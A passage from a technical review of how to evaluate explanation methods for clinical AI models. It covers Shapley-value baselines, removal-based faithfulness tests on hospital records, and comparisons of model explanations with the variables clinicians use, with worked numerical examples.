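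The results for real patients were less clear because nobody knows what their healthy images would look like. Geiger and colleagues measured how far the generated images were from real healthy ones in the classifier's internal features. For brain scans, the distance was 291 for the autoencoder and 814 for the diffusion model, compared with 1,240 for the diseased images. The autoencoder's images were much more realistic by this measure, yet the two baselines produced almost equally good overlap. For chest X-rays, neither method's images were much closer to healthy ones than the diseased images were, with distances of 388 and 348 compared with 414. However, adding noise to the generated baselines made the overlap worse on all three datasets.

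Geiger and colleagues describe the improved attributions as more faithful, but overlap with a specialist's markings measures plausibility. They also ran ablation tests, which come closer to measuring faithfulness, but discounted them because they expected a map restricted to the marked regions to score best, and it did not do so consistently. They suggest that replacing pixels may distort the image, or that the classifier may use information outside the marked regions. If it does use such information, the markings are the wrong standard for judging what the classifier relied on.

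A healthy version of the patient can also hide a model's mistakes. Suppose a model computes risk from lactate $l$ and from whether the bedside monitor is new, $s$:

$$F=0.10+0.10\,l+0.30\,s.$$

The patient has $l=s=1$ and a predicted risk of 0.50. If the reference is a healthy version of this patient, with normal lactate but still next to the new monitor, lactate gets 0.10 and the monitor gets nothing. If the reference is instead a healthy patient next to an old monitor, lactate still gets 0.10 but the monitor gets 0.30. The doctors would find the first explanation more plausible, but it doesn't show that the model depends on the monitor.

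Geiger and colleagues require the baseline to contain almost no evidence of disease. This offers some protection, because the healthy version still has a predicted risk of 0.40 and so doesn't meet the requirement. The autoencoder method would have to keep changing the image until the predicted risk was low enough, and might change the monitor too, whereas the diffusion method has no such check.

The overlap in their experiments is therefore partly a result of which pixels the methods changed. A pixel that doesn't change gets no credit, and both methods changed pixels inside the marked region more than those outside, on average 1.7 to 5.4 times as much. But these changes alone don't explain the overlap. When Geiger and colleagues used the difference between the two images as the explanation, without the classifier's sensitivities, between 87 and 97 per cent of it fell outside the marked region.

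It is unclear how well the approach would work for hospital records. Duell, Seisenberger and Fan applied it to tables of medical data, but Geiger and colleagues note that this earlier work did not compare the healthy version with other baselines. A healthy version of a patient with sepsis would need a plausible value for every measurement, including those that treatment has already changed.

### When two variables carry the same information

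Specifying a reference population does not settle how to fill in a missing value. Suppose a model returns $F=x_1$, where $x_1$ is mean blood pressure, and does not take systolic pressure $x_2$, the peak pressure in each heartbeat, as an input. Both variables are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from their averages, and their correlation is 0.9. The patient has $x_1=x_2=1$.

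Interventional Shapley values do not account for the correlation between mean and systolic pressure. Mean pressure contributes 1 whenever it is added, and systolic pressure contributes 0, so their scores are 1 and 0.

Conditional Shapley values, another name for observational ones, take the correlation into account. If only systolic pressure is known, the best guess for mean pressure is 0.9, so

$$v(\varnothing)=0,\qquad v(\{1\})=1,\qquad v(\{2\})=0.9,\qquad v(\{1,2\})=1.$$

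Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0)+(1-0.9)\bigr]=0.55,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.9-0)+(1-1)\bigr]=0.45.$$

Systolic pressure gets nearly half of the credit although the model doesn't use it. For another patient with an average mean pressure and a high systolic pressure ($x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$), the model returns exactly its average prediction, but the conditional scores are −0.45 for mean pressure and +0.45 for systolic pressure. This is because the high systolic pressure suggests a higher prediction, and the mean pressure then corrects this.

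Conditional scores also depend on which variables the explanation includes. If the hospital records the first patient's systolic pressure twice, under two names, the score for mean pressure drops from 0.55 to 0.40 and each copy of the systolic pressure gets 0.30, although the model and the patient haven't changed. Similarly, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues found that adding body mass index, which the mortality model didn't use, to the explanation reduced the relative importance of the variables that the model did use.

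Researchers disagree about which kind of value is right. Janzing and colleagues object to conditional values because they give credit to variables the model doesn't use. Frye and colleagues object to interventional values because they require running the model on impossible patients. For example, combining one patient's mean pressure with another's systolic pressure can produce a systolic pressure below the mean, which is impossible. The model's output for such a patient may be arbitrary because nothing in its training constrained it. Deletion tests have the same problem.

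The choice between conditional and interventional values depends on whether a model's behaviour on such patients matters. If the two pressures were perfectly correlated, a model that returned $x_1$ and another that returned $x_2$ would make identical predictions for every real patient. Conditional values would be ½ and ½ for both models, while interventional values would show which pressure each model uses. This difference would matter only if the sensor for one of the pressures failed, because the model that uses that pressure would then go wrong.

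Chen and colleagues conclude that neither interventional nor conditional values are right in general. They call interventional values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", and they consider interventional values the better choice for most explanations of a model. Their experiment on loan applications adds little support for this preference, because it tested the values by resetting variables to their averages in a linear model. Resetting a variable this way changes the output by exactly its interventional value, so interventional values were almost certain to do better.

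Their case for conditional values is also weaker than it first looks. In the simulated search for genes behind a drug response, they had used a linear model that tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. When they switched to one that spreads its weights over the whole group, interventional values did about as well as conditional values had done for the original model. Fitting the new model took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation for the old one took six hours. But replacing the model doesn't help a hospital that needs to explain the one it already uses.

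A doctor can therefore use interventional values to see which recorded values a prediction depends on, and conditional values to see what can be inferred about the prediction from a measurement. Conditional values could be useful while some test results are still missing, or for checking whether a model's predictions vary with a sensitive variable, such as ethnicity, that its developers deliberately left out. Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis could also detect such a relationship.

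### How to divide an interaction

The Shapley value and integrated gradients can disagree about an interaction even when they use the same reference patient. Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, argue that this disagreement can mislead doctors. They divide the change in a model's output between two patients into parts for each variable alone and for each interaction. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the variables involved. Aumann-SHAP instead breaks each variable's change into small steps, averages each step's contribution over all possible orders of the steps, and adds up these averages for each variable.

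For the interaction $x_1x_2^2$, with both variables going from 0 to 1, an equal split gives each variable ½. If each variable instead changes in two equal steps, the steps can be taken in six orders, and averaging over them gives $x_1$ a share of 0.42. As the number of steps grows, the shares approach ⅓ for $x_1$ and ⅔ for $x_2$, which are the integrated gradients of the interaction. Belahcen and Mussard treat these as the true shares and call the equal split biased. This assumes that integrated gradients is the right method, and the example gives no independent reason to prefer it.

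Their medical example uses a tree-based model of heart disease, fitted to data on 303 patients. It compares a patient without the disease to one with it, and the interaction among three variables accounts for 0.0103 of the change in the model's output:

| Variable | Without disease | With disease | Equal split | Aumann-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol | 240 mg/dl | 258 mg/dl | +0.0034 | −0.0044 |
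| Highest heart rate during exercise | 171 | 157 | +0.0034 | +0.0069 |
| ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise | 0.9 mm | 2.6 mm | +0.0034 | +0.0077 |

Belahcen and Mussard prove that an interaction disappears if any one of its variables returns to its baseline value. Setting the second patient's cholesterol back to 240 would therefore remove the full +0.0103. This is hard to reconcile with describing cholesterol as a suppressor of the interaction, and it undermines their claim that the positive credit for cholesterol is a sign error that could direct treatment at the wrong target.

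An invented interaction shows how this can happen. Let $t_1$ and $t_2$ go from 0 for the first patient to 1 for the second, and let the interaction be $t_1(5-4t_1)\,t_2$, which is 1 for the second patient. For a given $t_2$, the interaction grows until $t_1$ reaches 0.625 and then shrinks. Along the diagonal, the decline is weighted more heavily because $t_2$ is larger by then, so with many steps the first variable's share is −0.17 and the second's is 1.17. Yet returning the first variable to 0 would remove the whole interaction.

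There are other reasons not to rely on the negative sign. The proof that the shares converge as the steps get smaller covers only smooth models, and a tree-based model's predictions jump at thresholds. The example also covers only one pair of patients, and the negative share is for one interaction, not for cholesterol's total contribution. In a larger comparison on loan data, the two ways of dividing interactions ranked the variables differently in only 17 of 138 cases.

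The equal split of +0.0034 is no better a guide to what the model would predict at a different cholesterol level. To find that out, a doctor can set the cholesterol to 240, leave the other values unchanged and run the model again.

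## Testing attributions on hospital records by removing variables

If a model relies on a variable, removing that variable from the patient's record should usually change the prediction. Testing one variable at a time is practical for a model with 25 inputs, such as GITO. But a full hospital record can hold thousands of laboratory results and diagnosis codes, and an explanation usually names several of them, so researchers often remove all the named variables at once. This test meets Jacovi and Goldberg's condition that a test of faithfulness must not rely on people's opinions, because nobody has to judge whether the explanation looks right.

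### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for one patient

*Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the prediction after removing the variables that an explanation ranks highest. *Sufficiency* is the drop after removing everything else and keeping only those variables. Sarpong and Commey credit both terms to DeYoung and colleagues. For a set $S$ of top-ranked variables,

$$\mathrm{comp}(S)=F(x)-F(x_{\text{without }S}),\qquad \mathrm{suff}(S)=F(x)-F(x_{\text{only }S}).$$

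A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The term "sufficiency" is confusing because a low score means the named variables are nearly sufficient for the prediction.

Suppose a model predicts a 0.05 risk of death for the average patient and adds 0.30 for high lactate, 0.15 for a fast heart rate, 0.10 for old age and nothing for abnormal sodium. A patient with all four has a predicted risk of 0.60. "Removing" a variable means replacing its value with the average patient's. The last column shows comprehensiveness multiplied by one minus sufficiency, which is how the benchmark described below combines the two.

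| Explanation names | Risk without them | Comprehensiveness | Risk with only them | Sufficiency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, heart rate | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Heart rate, age | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Age, sodium | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

In each row, comprehensiveness and sufficiency add up to 0.55, the difference between this patient's risk and the average patient's. This happens whenever a model only adds up contributions, so measuring sufficiency as well adds no information about such a model.

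The two measures can give conflicting results when variables interact. Suppose another model adds 0.40 to the risk if lactate is high *or* bicarbonate is low, and the patient has both. An explanation that names only lactate has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible, because low bicarbonate alone keeps the risk up. If the model instead requires both abnormalities, naming only lactate gives 0.40 on both measures, which is good for comprehensiveness but bad for sufficiency.

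Variables that lower the predicted risk cause another problem. If high lactate adds 0.20 to a patient's predicted risk and youth subtracts 0.20, these may be the two most influential variables, but removing both leaves the prediction unchanged. Sarpong and Commey describe the usual test as ranking variables by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. The test would therefore remove both variables together and give an accurate explanation of this prediction a comprehensiveness of 0.

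### The PyHealth benchmark

Fan and colleagues used these measures to compare six attribution methods on MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the Boston hospital that supplied most of GITO's data. They published their code in PyHealth, an open-source toolkit for clinical models. The models predicted death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. For each task, Fan and colleagues trained three networks:

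- StageNet, a recurrent network, which reads the record step by step
- a Transformer, which uses attention (weights that control how much each part of the record draws on the others)
- StageAttn, which is StageNet with an added attention layer

This gave nine combinations of model and task. The datasets held between 137,778 and 220,853 cases, but the comparison used about 1,000 randomly chosen cases because SHAP and LIME are slow. As a control, Fan and colleagues also ranked the variables at random. The table counts the combinations in which each method had the better combined score. Gradient-weighted attention could be tested in only six combinations because StageNet has no attention layer.

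| Method | How it scores a variable | Beat random ranking | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | Weights the attention maps by their gradients and combines them | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | Follows a path from the baseline in 50 steps | 9 of 9 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | Estimates Shapley values from sampled groups of variables | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
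| GIM | Adjusts gradients for parts of the network that compensate for each other | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | Passes differences from a baseline back through the network, layer by layer | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | Fits a simple model to 200 variations of the case | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than a random ranking in three of nine combinations, which is good reason to distrust them on models like these. DeepLIFT did worse than random only on models with attention. The result for integrated gradients is encouraging, and Fan and colleagues report that it was close to the best method where it did not come first.

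Their preference for gradient-weighted attention over integrated gradients has less support. If each of the six comparisons were a coin toss, gradient-weighted attention would win at least four 34 per cent of the time. But it is about 15 times faster than integrated gradients.

Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 mortality predictions would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME, and they call such methods computationally infeasible. This is a fair objection to using SHAP to audit a whole hospital, but 300 hours is about eight seconds per prediction, which a doctor at the bedside could probably tolerate.

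Some of the models performed poorly. The Transformer predicted length of stay with 24 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for StageNet, and the ketoacidosis models had an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.1, where 1 is perfect. Methods other than integrated gradients beat gradient-weighted attention only on the length-of-stay Transformer, and Fan and colleagues blame the model's inadequate training for this. The result still matters, because a hospital most needs a faithful explanation when the model is bad.

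The paper also omits details that could change the ranking: the value that replaced a removed variable, the share of variables removed, and confidence intervals. If the replacement values matched the baseline for integrated gradients, that method would have had an advantage.

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) is less favourable to integrated gradients. It applied a version for time series to intensive-care data and found that most of the credit went to one or two variables. Scores from another method, FIT, changed abruptly, although patients' measurements usually change smoothly. Neither pattern shows that the scores are unfaithful, because the model may really rely on so few variables or react to small changes. Removing the variables would test this better than judging whether the pattern looks sensible.

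Fan and colleagues' models predict what happens under the care patients usually receive, so their results don't directly cover counterfactual predictions. They also don't cover the softmax scores that GITO displays. But the same test could apply to a treatment effect. The earlier model of age and lactate predicted that the example patient's blood pressure would be 52 mmHg without the drug and 65 with it. Setting age to the average raises both predictions by 6 and leaves the effect at 13. Setting lactate to the average changes the predictions to 54 and 64, so the effect falls to 10. For the choice of treatment, age therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0 and lactate has one of 3 mmHg.

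### An earlier benchmark based on recorded alarms

Before Fan and colleagues' study, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2024) had tested explanations from explainable AI (XAI) by comparing them with events that a hospital's monitoring system had recorded, without removing any variables. One of the models predicted whether an adult on an Australian ward would trigger a deterioration alarm within eight hours. When the model correctly predicted an alarm, the researchers checked whether the top-ranked variable matched the measurement that set it off, such as low oxygen saturation.

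The study's preprint, *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023), reports the following matches. Deep Taylor decomposition divides a neural network's output among its inputs layer by layer.

| Model and method | Matches, all correct predictions | Predictions with an administrative variable on top |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees, SHAP | 48% | 37% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% |
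| Neural network, Deep Taylor decomposition | 73% | 2.7% |

Administrative variables, such as the length of stay so far, can't set off an alarm. When Brankovic and colleagues left out predictions attributed to these variables, the match rose to between 75 and 80 per cent for all three. It rose only because the excluded cases had all counted as mismatches. For example, 48 per cent of all cases is 76 per cent of the 63 per cent that remained.

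This comparison tests whether an explanation anticipates what will happen to the patient, not whether it reports what the model used. If a model correctly predicted a drop in oxygen saturation from a rising respiratory rate, a faithful explanation would cite respiratory rate and be counted as a mismatch. The decision trees may actually have relied on length of stay. Excluding those cases makes the explanations look better by removing some of the information most useful to anyone auditing the model.

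In the preprint, explanations of the deterioration models agreed with each other on the top variable in 84 per cent of cases, but on the top two in only 20 per cent and on the top three in under 3 per cent. For models of children's readmission to hospital, they agreed on the top variable in 55 per cent of cases. Different models can rely on different variables, so some of this disagreement may reflect real differences between the models. The published paper concludes that the explanations are not trustworthy enough to guide treatment but may help troubleshoot models. A senior clinician commented on the results, but the matching used only the recorded alarms.

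### Checking scores against exact ablation

Researchers can compare each score with the exact effect of an ablation, rather than testing only whether a ranking beats a random one. Mu and Chen (2026) did this in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* for models that use discharge notes to predict whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital.

The scores are for internal features of the model, not for input variables. Mu and Chen used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at each word. A general-purpose language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then labelled each feature after seeing the ten passages that activated it most. The score of feature $j$ is

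$$A_j=\sum_t z_{t,j}\,(\nabla_t s\cdot w_j).$$

Here $s$ is the prediction in log-odds, $z_{t,j}$ is the activity of feature $j$ at word $t$, and $w_j$ is the direction in the internal state that represents the feature. The gradient $\nabla_t s$ measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the state at that word. The formula estimates how much subtracting the feature completely would lower the prediction. Scoring every feature this way takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, while exact ablation takes a separate run for each feature.

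The estimate could be badly wrong because it uses only the sensitivity at the patient's own values, which misses an effect that has levelled off. Mu and Chen therefore ablated about 180 features in each of 30 notes: the 100 most active and the 100 with the largest scores, which partly overlapped. The average rank correlation between the scores and the exact effects was 0.976, but the scores were less accurate about the sizes of the effects, with a mean relative error of 0.38.

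This is much better evidence of faithfulness than a resemblance to medical knowledge. For these notes, a feature that ranked high changed the prediction more when Mu and Chen removed it. But the check could not detect a feature that had a large effect despite a low score and low activity, because such a feature would not have been among the 180. Mu and Chen also removed features one at a time, so two features that can replace each other might each seem unimportant.

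The correlation also doesn't show that the labels are right. Mu and Chen's main table lists a feature called "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, which raises the predicted risk by an average of 0.15 in log-odds. Their appendix describes the same feature as any new or worsening symptom. The sample passage that activates it mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which sounds more like advice on when to call a surgeon than a description of lung disease. Even if the score is accurate, a doctor who reads the label could draw the wrong conclusion from it.

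The appendix also contains a feature for a soft abdomen, often with normal bowel sounds. These findings are usually reassuring, but the feature raises the predicted risk by 0.21, more than any feature in the main table. Mu and Chen say the main table contains the largest scores and describe it as clinically plausible, but they left this feature out of it. They acknowledge that clinicians should check the labels.

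### What removal does to a patient's record

Removal tests, like interventional Shapley values, can run a model on patient records unlike any in its training data. For example, replacing a high lactate with an average value leaves a record that still shows the acidic blood the high lactate caused. An explanation could score high on comprehensiveness by selecting the variables whose removal produces the least realistic record.

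Madsen and colleagues divide faithfulness into two conditions. *Agreement* means that the scores predict the effect of an intervention, and *validity* means that training prepared the model for the altered input. Mu and Chen's rank correlation measures agreement. Validity is more doubtful in their case. During training they subtracted only features for formatting and for the placeholders that hide patients' identities, so the model didn't learn what to do when a clinical feature is missing.

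More realistic replacement values can improve the test, but they also change what it measures. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) define three ways to remove a measurement: delete it, replace it with the median of the training patients, or replace it with the same patient's nearest value in time. They prefer the nearest value because it gives the most realistic record. But if a patient's heart rate is 120, 122 and 121 in successive hours, replacing the middle reading with a neighbour will hardly change the prediction, even if the model relies heavily on heart rate. The test therefore detects reliance on sudden changes but can miss reliance on a persistent abnormality.

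Yeo and colleagues' own method had the best average comprehensiveness on four of five types of model. This was partly to be expected, because they train its feature selector to preserve the prediction when only the selected features remain and to change it when those features are removed. These goals are close to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the measures used to test the method.

A sensible precaution is to try several replacement values and check whether the ranking of methods stays the same. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) does this with a classifier that describes each stretch of a time series by a set of weights. The paper replaces the weights with zeros, equal weights or the training average. It also includes a reversed ranking, a useful control because removing the supposedly least important parts first should do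 less damage than removing parts at random.

### Retraining the model

Another way to deal with unfamiliar records is to remove the variables from the training data too and train a new model. Any loss of accuracy should then come from the missing information, since the new model has learned from records with the same kind of gaps. *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2022) used this method on models that predict death in hospital using data from the first 24 hours in intensive care.

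Each patient's record had 164 variables for each of 24 hours, or 3,936 values. Meng and colleagues replaced the top-ranked 10 per cent with the training average, retrained the model and measured its accuracy, then repeated this for 20 per cent and so on up to 100. The table summarises accuracy over these steps, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Lower numbers are better because they mean accuracy fell faster.

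| Ranking method | LSTM | TCN | Transformer | IMV-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.615 | 0.605 | 0.662 | 0.669 |
| Shapley values, by sampling | 0.628 | 0.613 | 0.655 | 0.668 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.588 | 0.465 |
| Ablation of single values | 0.438 | 0.479 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| ArchDetect | 0.369 | 0.446 | 0.379 | 0.382 |

The LSTM and IMV-LSTM are recurrent networks, and the TCN is a convolutional network, which detects patterns within stretches of time. ArchDetect, the best method here, measures how much the output changes when one value is added to an all-zero baseline, relative to the size of that value.

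These results fit poorly with Fan and colleagues' benchmark. SHAP beat the random ranking in all nine of their combinations, but here sampled Shapley values did about as well as random on all four models, slightly worse on the LSTM and TCN and slightly better on the other two. Integrated gradients helped a great deal on the IMV-LSTM and hardly at all on the TCN. Some of the difference may come from how Meng and colleagues set up the methods. Sampling may be too noisy when there are 3,936 values to score, and most methods that needed a baseline used random numbers between 0 and 1, while ArchDetect used zeros. A hospital therefore can't assume that an attribution method that ranks well in a published comparison will work on its own model.

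Retraining also tests a different model from the one the hospital uses. Suppose the original model relies on mean blood pressure and ignores systolic pressure, and the two are almost perfectly correlated. A faithful attribution would identify mean pressure as important. But when mean pressure is removed, the new model uses systolic pressure instead and is nearly as accurate, so the attribution scores poorly despite being correct. The new model could also learn to predict death partly from which values were replaced, because these differ between patients and are chosen using the attribution.

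### Training with masked inputs

Madsen and colleagues propose training the model from the start to handle removed inputs. They trained Steerling-8B, a general language model, to fill in words hidden at random, so inputs with hidden words resemble its training data. Developers of a clinical model could likewise hide random measurements during training, then use the same "hidden" marker to remove variables when they test attributions. Unlike retraining after each removal, this tests the model that the hospital uses.

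The approach can be used on an existing model only if the hospital is willing to train it further. Correlated variables can also still stand in for each other. A model trained with hidden values will learn to estimate a missing mean pressure from the systolic pressure, much as conditional Shapley values do, so hiding one of them may barely change the prediction. Testers would have to hide correlated variables together as well as separately. If hiding either pressure alone changes little but hiding both changes a lot, the model depends on information that the two share.

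None of these removal tests uses clinicians' judgment. Yeo and colleagues assess clinical plausibility separately, by comparing attributions with a standard score of organ failure and by collecting clinicians' ratings. If a model relies on the serial number of the bedside monitor, an explanation that attributes its predictions to the serial number will do well on a removal test, and one that attributes them to lactate will do badly, regardless of what clinicians think of either.

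## Comparing highlighted variables with those that clinicians use

Removal tests check an attribution against the model, but many medical papers compare the highest-ranked variables with those that clinicians consider important, and take a match as a good sign. Researchers can take the list of variables that clinicians use from a clinical guideline, ask clinicians what they rely on, or infer it from clinicians' decisions. These sources often give different lists.

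### What doctors say they use and what affects their decisions

Clinicians may not use the variables that a guideline recommends. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995) talked to British family doctors about treating high cholesterol. The great majority either had no protocol for it or didn't follow the one they had.

Asking doctors what they rely on assumes that they know. *Judgement analysis* avoids this assumption. The researcher shows a doctor many constructed cases in which the variables, called cues, take different values, and then fits a regression to the doctor's answers:

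$$J_k=\sum_i w_i z_{ik}+e_k.$$

$J_k$ is the doctor's rating of case $k$, $z_{ik}$ is the value of cue $i$ in that case, and $e_k$ is the part of the rating that the cues don't explain. Ratings and cues are both measured in standard deviations from their averages, so a weight $w_i$ of 0.38 means that raising the cue by one standard deviation raises the rating by 0.38 standard deviations. Much like a removal test on a model, the method infers what the doctor relies on from how the ratings change with the cues.

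Evans and colleagues recruited 35 doctors in and around Plymouth in 1993 and showed each of them 130 imaginary patients on a computer. The screen listed 13 cues for each patient, and the doctor marked on a line from 0 to 100 per cent how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The researchers generated the cases so that the correlation between any two cues was below 0.20, which let them separate the cues' influences by regression. Afterwards the doctors rated how much each cue had affected their decisions, from 0 to 10. The table compares the answers of 34 doctors with the weights of the 33 whose ratings were usable.

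| Cue | Said it made them more likely to prescribe | Had a significant positive weight | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 of 34 | 31 of 33 | 0.38 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 | 0.09 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Patient wants treatment | 27 | 16 | 0.17 |
| Smoking | 11 | 3 | −0.09 |

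Of the 13 cues, the average doctor claimed to have used about ten, while the regression found significant weights for about four. Doctors were usually right when they said they had ignored a cue, but much less reliable when they said they had used one.

A weight that isn't significant may not be zero. If the cues explained half of the variation in a doctor's ratings, a weight would have to reach about 0.13 to be significant with 130 cases, so some doctors may have used family history a little. But this can't explain the whole gap. Doctors gave family history a median rating of 7 and cholesterol a median of 9, yet the average weight of family history was only a sixth of that of cholesterol. The regression could also miss a doctor who considers family history only when cholesterol is very high, because it has no interaction terms.

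Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew which risk factors mattered but found it too hard to weigh them all at once. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) offers another possibility. In one of its experiments, 30 family doctors chose which information to look at before deciding whether to prescribe. Their ratings of how much each piece of information influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not of what had affected their decisions. Doctors may therefore be reporting the information they read in the belief that they used it.

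The doctors also disagreed with each other. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, but 19 said they were less likely to treat a smoker and 11 said they were more likely to. Some thought the drug was a waste of money for a patient who smokes, and others wanted to withhold it until the patient stopped smoking. Backlund, Skånér and colleagues (2004), in *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, found the same split when they asked 20 doctors to think aloud while deciding on treatment.

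These figures are three decades old, and prescribing has changed a great deal since, but they still show that a reference list can depend on how researchers obtain it. Nearly all of these doctors said they used family history, but only about a fifth measurably did. An explanation that highlights family history would therefore match many more of the doctors if researchers relied on what the doctors said.

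### What nurses rely on and what predicts deterioration

Even an accurate list of the variables clinicians use can differ from the variables that predict the outcome. In *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, Yang and Thompson (2016) asked 34 experienced nurses and 63 nursing students to judge which of 25 patients were at risk of acute deterioration. The cases came from real records, so the researchers knew which patients had gone on to intensive care, needed resuscitation or died.

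For each participant, they correlated the judgements with each of five vital signs, ignored the signs of the correlations, and divided each one by their sum. They did the same with the real outcomes. These are the median weights for the cases on paper:

| Vital sign | Weight in the judgements | Weight in predicting the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 0.275 | 0.320 |
| Heart rate | 0.265 | 0.248 |
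| Level of consciousness | 0.245 | 0.301 |
| Temperature | 0.149 | 0.052 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.057 | 0.079 |

Participants gave temperature almost three times the weight it had in predicting the outcome. The result was similar when they assessed the same cases on a computerised mannequin with a bedside monitor. A faithful explanation of a model that predicted deterioration well might therefore rank temperature lower than nurses would, and making the model more accurate could reduce its agreement with them.

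Yang and Thompson go too far in treating the weights from the outcomes as optimal. Twenty-five cases are few for estimating such weights, and a correlation detects only a straight-line relationship. If very high and very low temperatures are both dangerous, the two effects can cancel out, leaving a correlation close to zero even though temperature matters. The nurses may therefore have been partly right about temperature. Neither column shows whether changing a patient's temperature would change their outcome.

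### Heart traces and cardiologists' rules

Electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, are convenient for comparing explanations with clinical rules because guidelines specify which part of each heartbeat matters for a diagnosis. On the trace, a heartbeat starts with a small P wave. A tall spike, the QRS complex, follows as the signal spreads through the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. The T wave appears as the ventricles recover. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, and the ST segment lies between the QRS complex and the T wave.

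An earlier comparison, *ECG Feature Importance Rankings* (2024), tested variable-ranking methods against the measurements in cardiologists' decision rules. The task was to distinguish three heart conditions from healthy hearts. SHAP, LIME, the chi-squared test and the built-in rankings of random forests and logistic regression did well, while methods that shuffle a variable's values generally did badly.

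The chi-squared ranking matched the cardiologists' rules well, even though the test measures how strongly each variable is associated with the diagnosis and doesn't use any model. A good match with those rules therefore can't by itself show that a ranking describes a model.

The rankings also consistently placed the shape of the T wave high for left bundle branch block, a condition in which the electrical signal reaches the left ventricle late. Cardiologists don't use the T wave for this diagnosis. The high ranking needn't be a mistake, because a ventricle that is activated abnormally also tends to recover abnormally, which alters the T wave. A model can use this change even if cardiologists don't need it because they can see the widened QRS complex.

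In a larger comparison, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Local Inspection*) trained four neural networks, each to detect one condition, and explained them with 13 attribution methods. They added up the attributions over many heartbeats and measured the share that fell in the region that guidelines specify, rather than judging individual traces by eye. The table gives this share in per cent for some of the methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network layer by layer, and SIGN is a modification that uses only the sign of the input. The last row ranks each point by the height of the trace and ignores the network.

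| Method | AV block (PR interval) | Ischaemia (ST segment) | Right bundle branch block (QRS) | Left bundle branch block (QRS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with SIGN | 71.4 | 63.8 | 87.0 | 75.3 |
| Gradient times input | 56.9 | 47.7 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| DeepSHAP | 58.3 | 14.7 | 91.1 | 93.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 29.0 | 96.2 | 80.6 |
| LRP | 50.4 | 4.6 | 97.0 | 93.9 |
| Random scores | 34.0 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
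| Height of the trace | 12.2 | 35.1 | 60.7 | 46.5 |

All the methods in a column explain the same network, so the differences between them can't come from what the network learned. For ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, a cardiologist would conclude from the LRP scores that the network ignores the ST segment, but from the version with SIGN that the network relies on it. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than random scores on at least one condition. For both bundle branch blocks, the height of the trace alone did better than random, even though it uses no information about the network, because the region that matters happens to contain the tallest peak.

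Gumpfer and colleagues state that they measured plausibility, not faithfulness. They still describe the low shares as failures of the methods, which assumes that the networks rely on the ST segment. The networks probably do, since they classified the traces accurately, but confirming this would require a removal test.

Their explanation for the low shares is that many methods multiply the network's sensitivity by the height of the trace, which favours tall peaks. For integrated gradients, the average rank correlation with height was 0.69. A method with this property can still be faithful to the model. Suppose a model adds 10 points for each millivolt in the ST segment and 1 point for each millivolt at the R peak, the top of the QRS complex. If a patient has 0.1 millivolts in the ST segment and 1.5 at the peak, the ST segment adds 1 point to the score and the peak adds 1.5.

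| How the attribution is computed | ST segment | R peak |
|---|---|---|
| Weight times height, compared with a flat line | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Weight times the sign of the height | 10 | 1 |
| Weight times height, compared with a healthy beat that has the same peak | 1.0 | 0 |

The first row is correct when the baseline is a flat line, since removing the peak would lower the output more than removing the ST segment. The second row shows which part the model is more sensitive to per millivolt. Both rows are faithful to the model but measure different things, and only the second would look right to a cardiologist. The third row shows that a better baseline can also assign the credit to the ST segment while preserving completeness.

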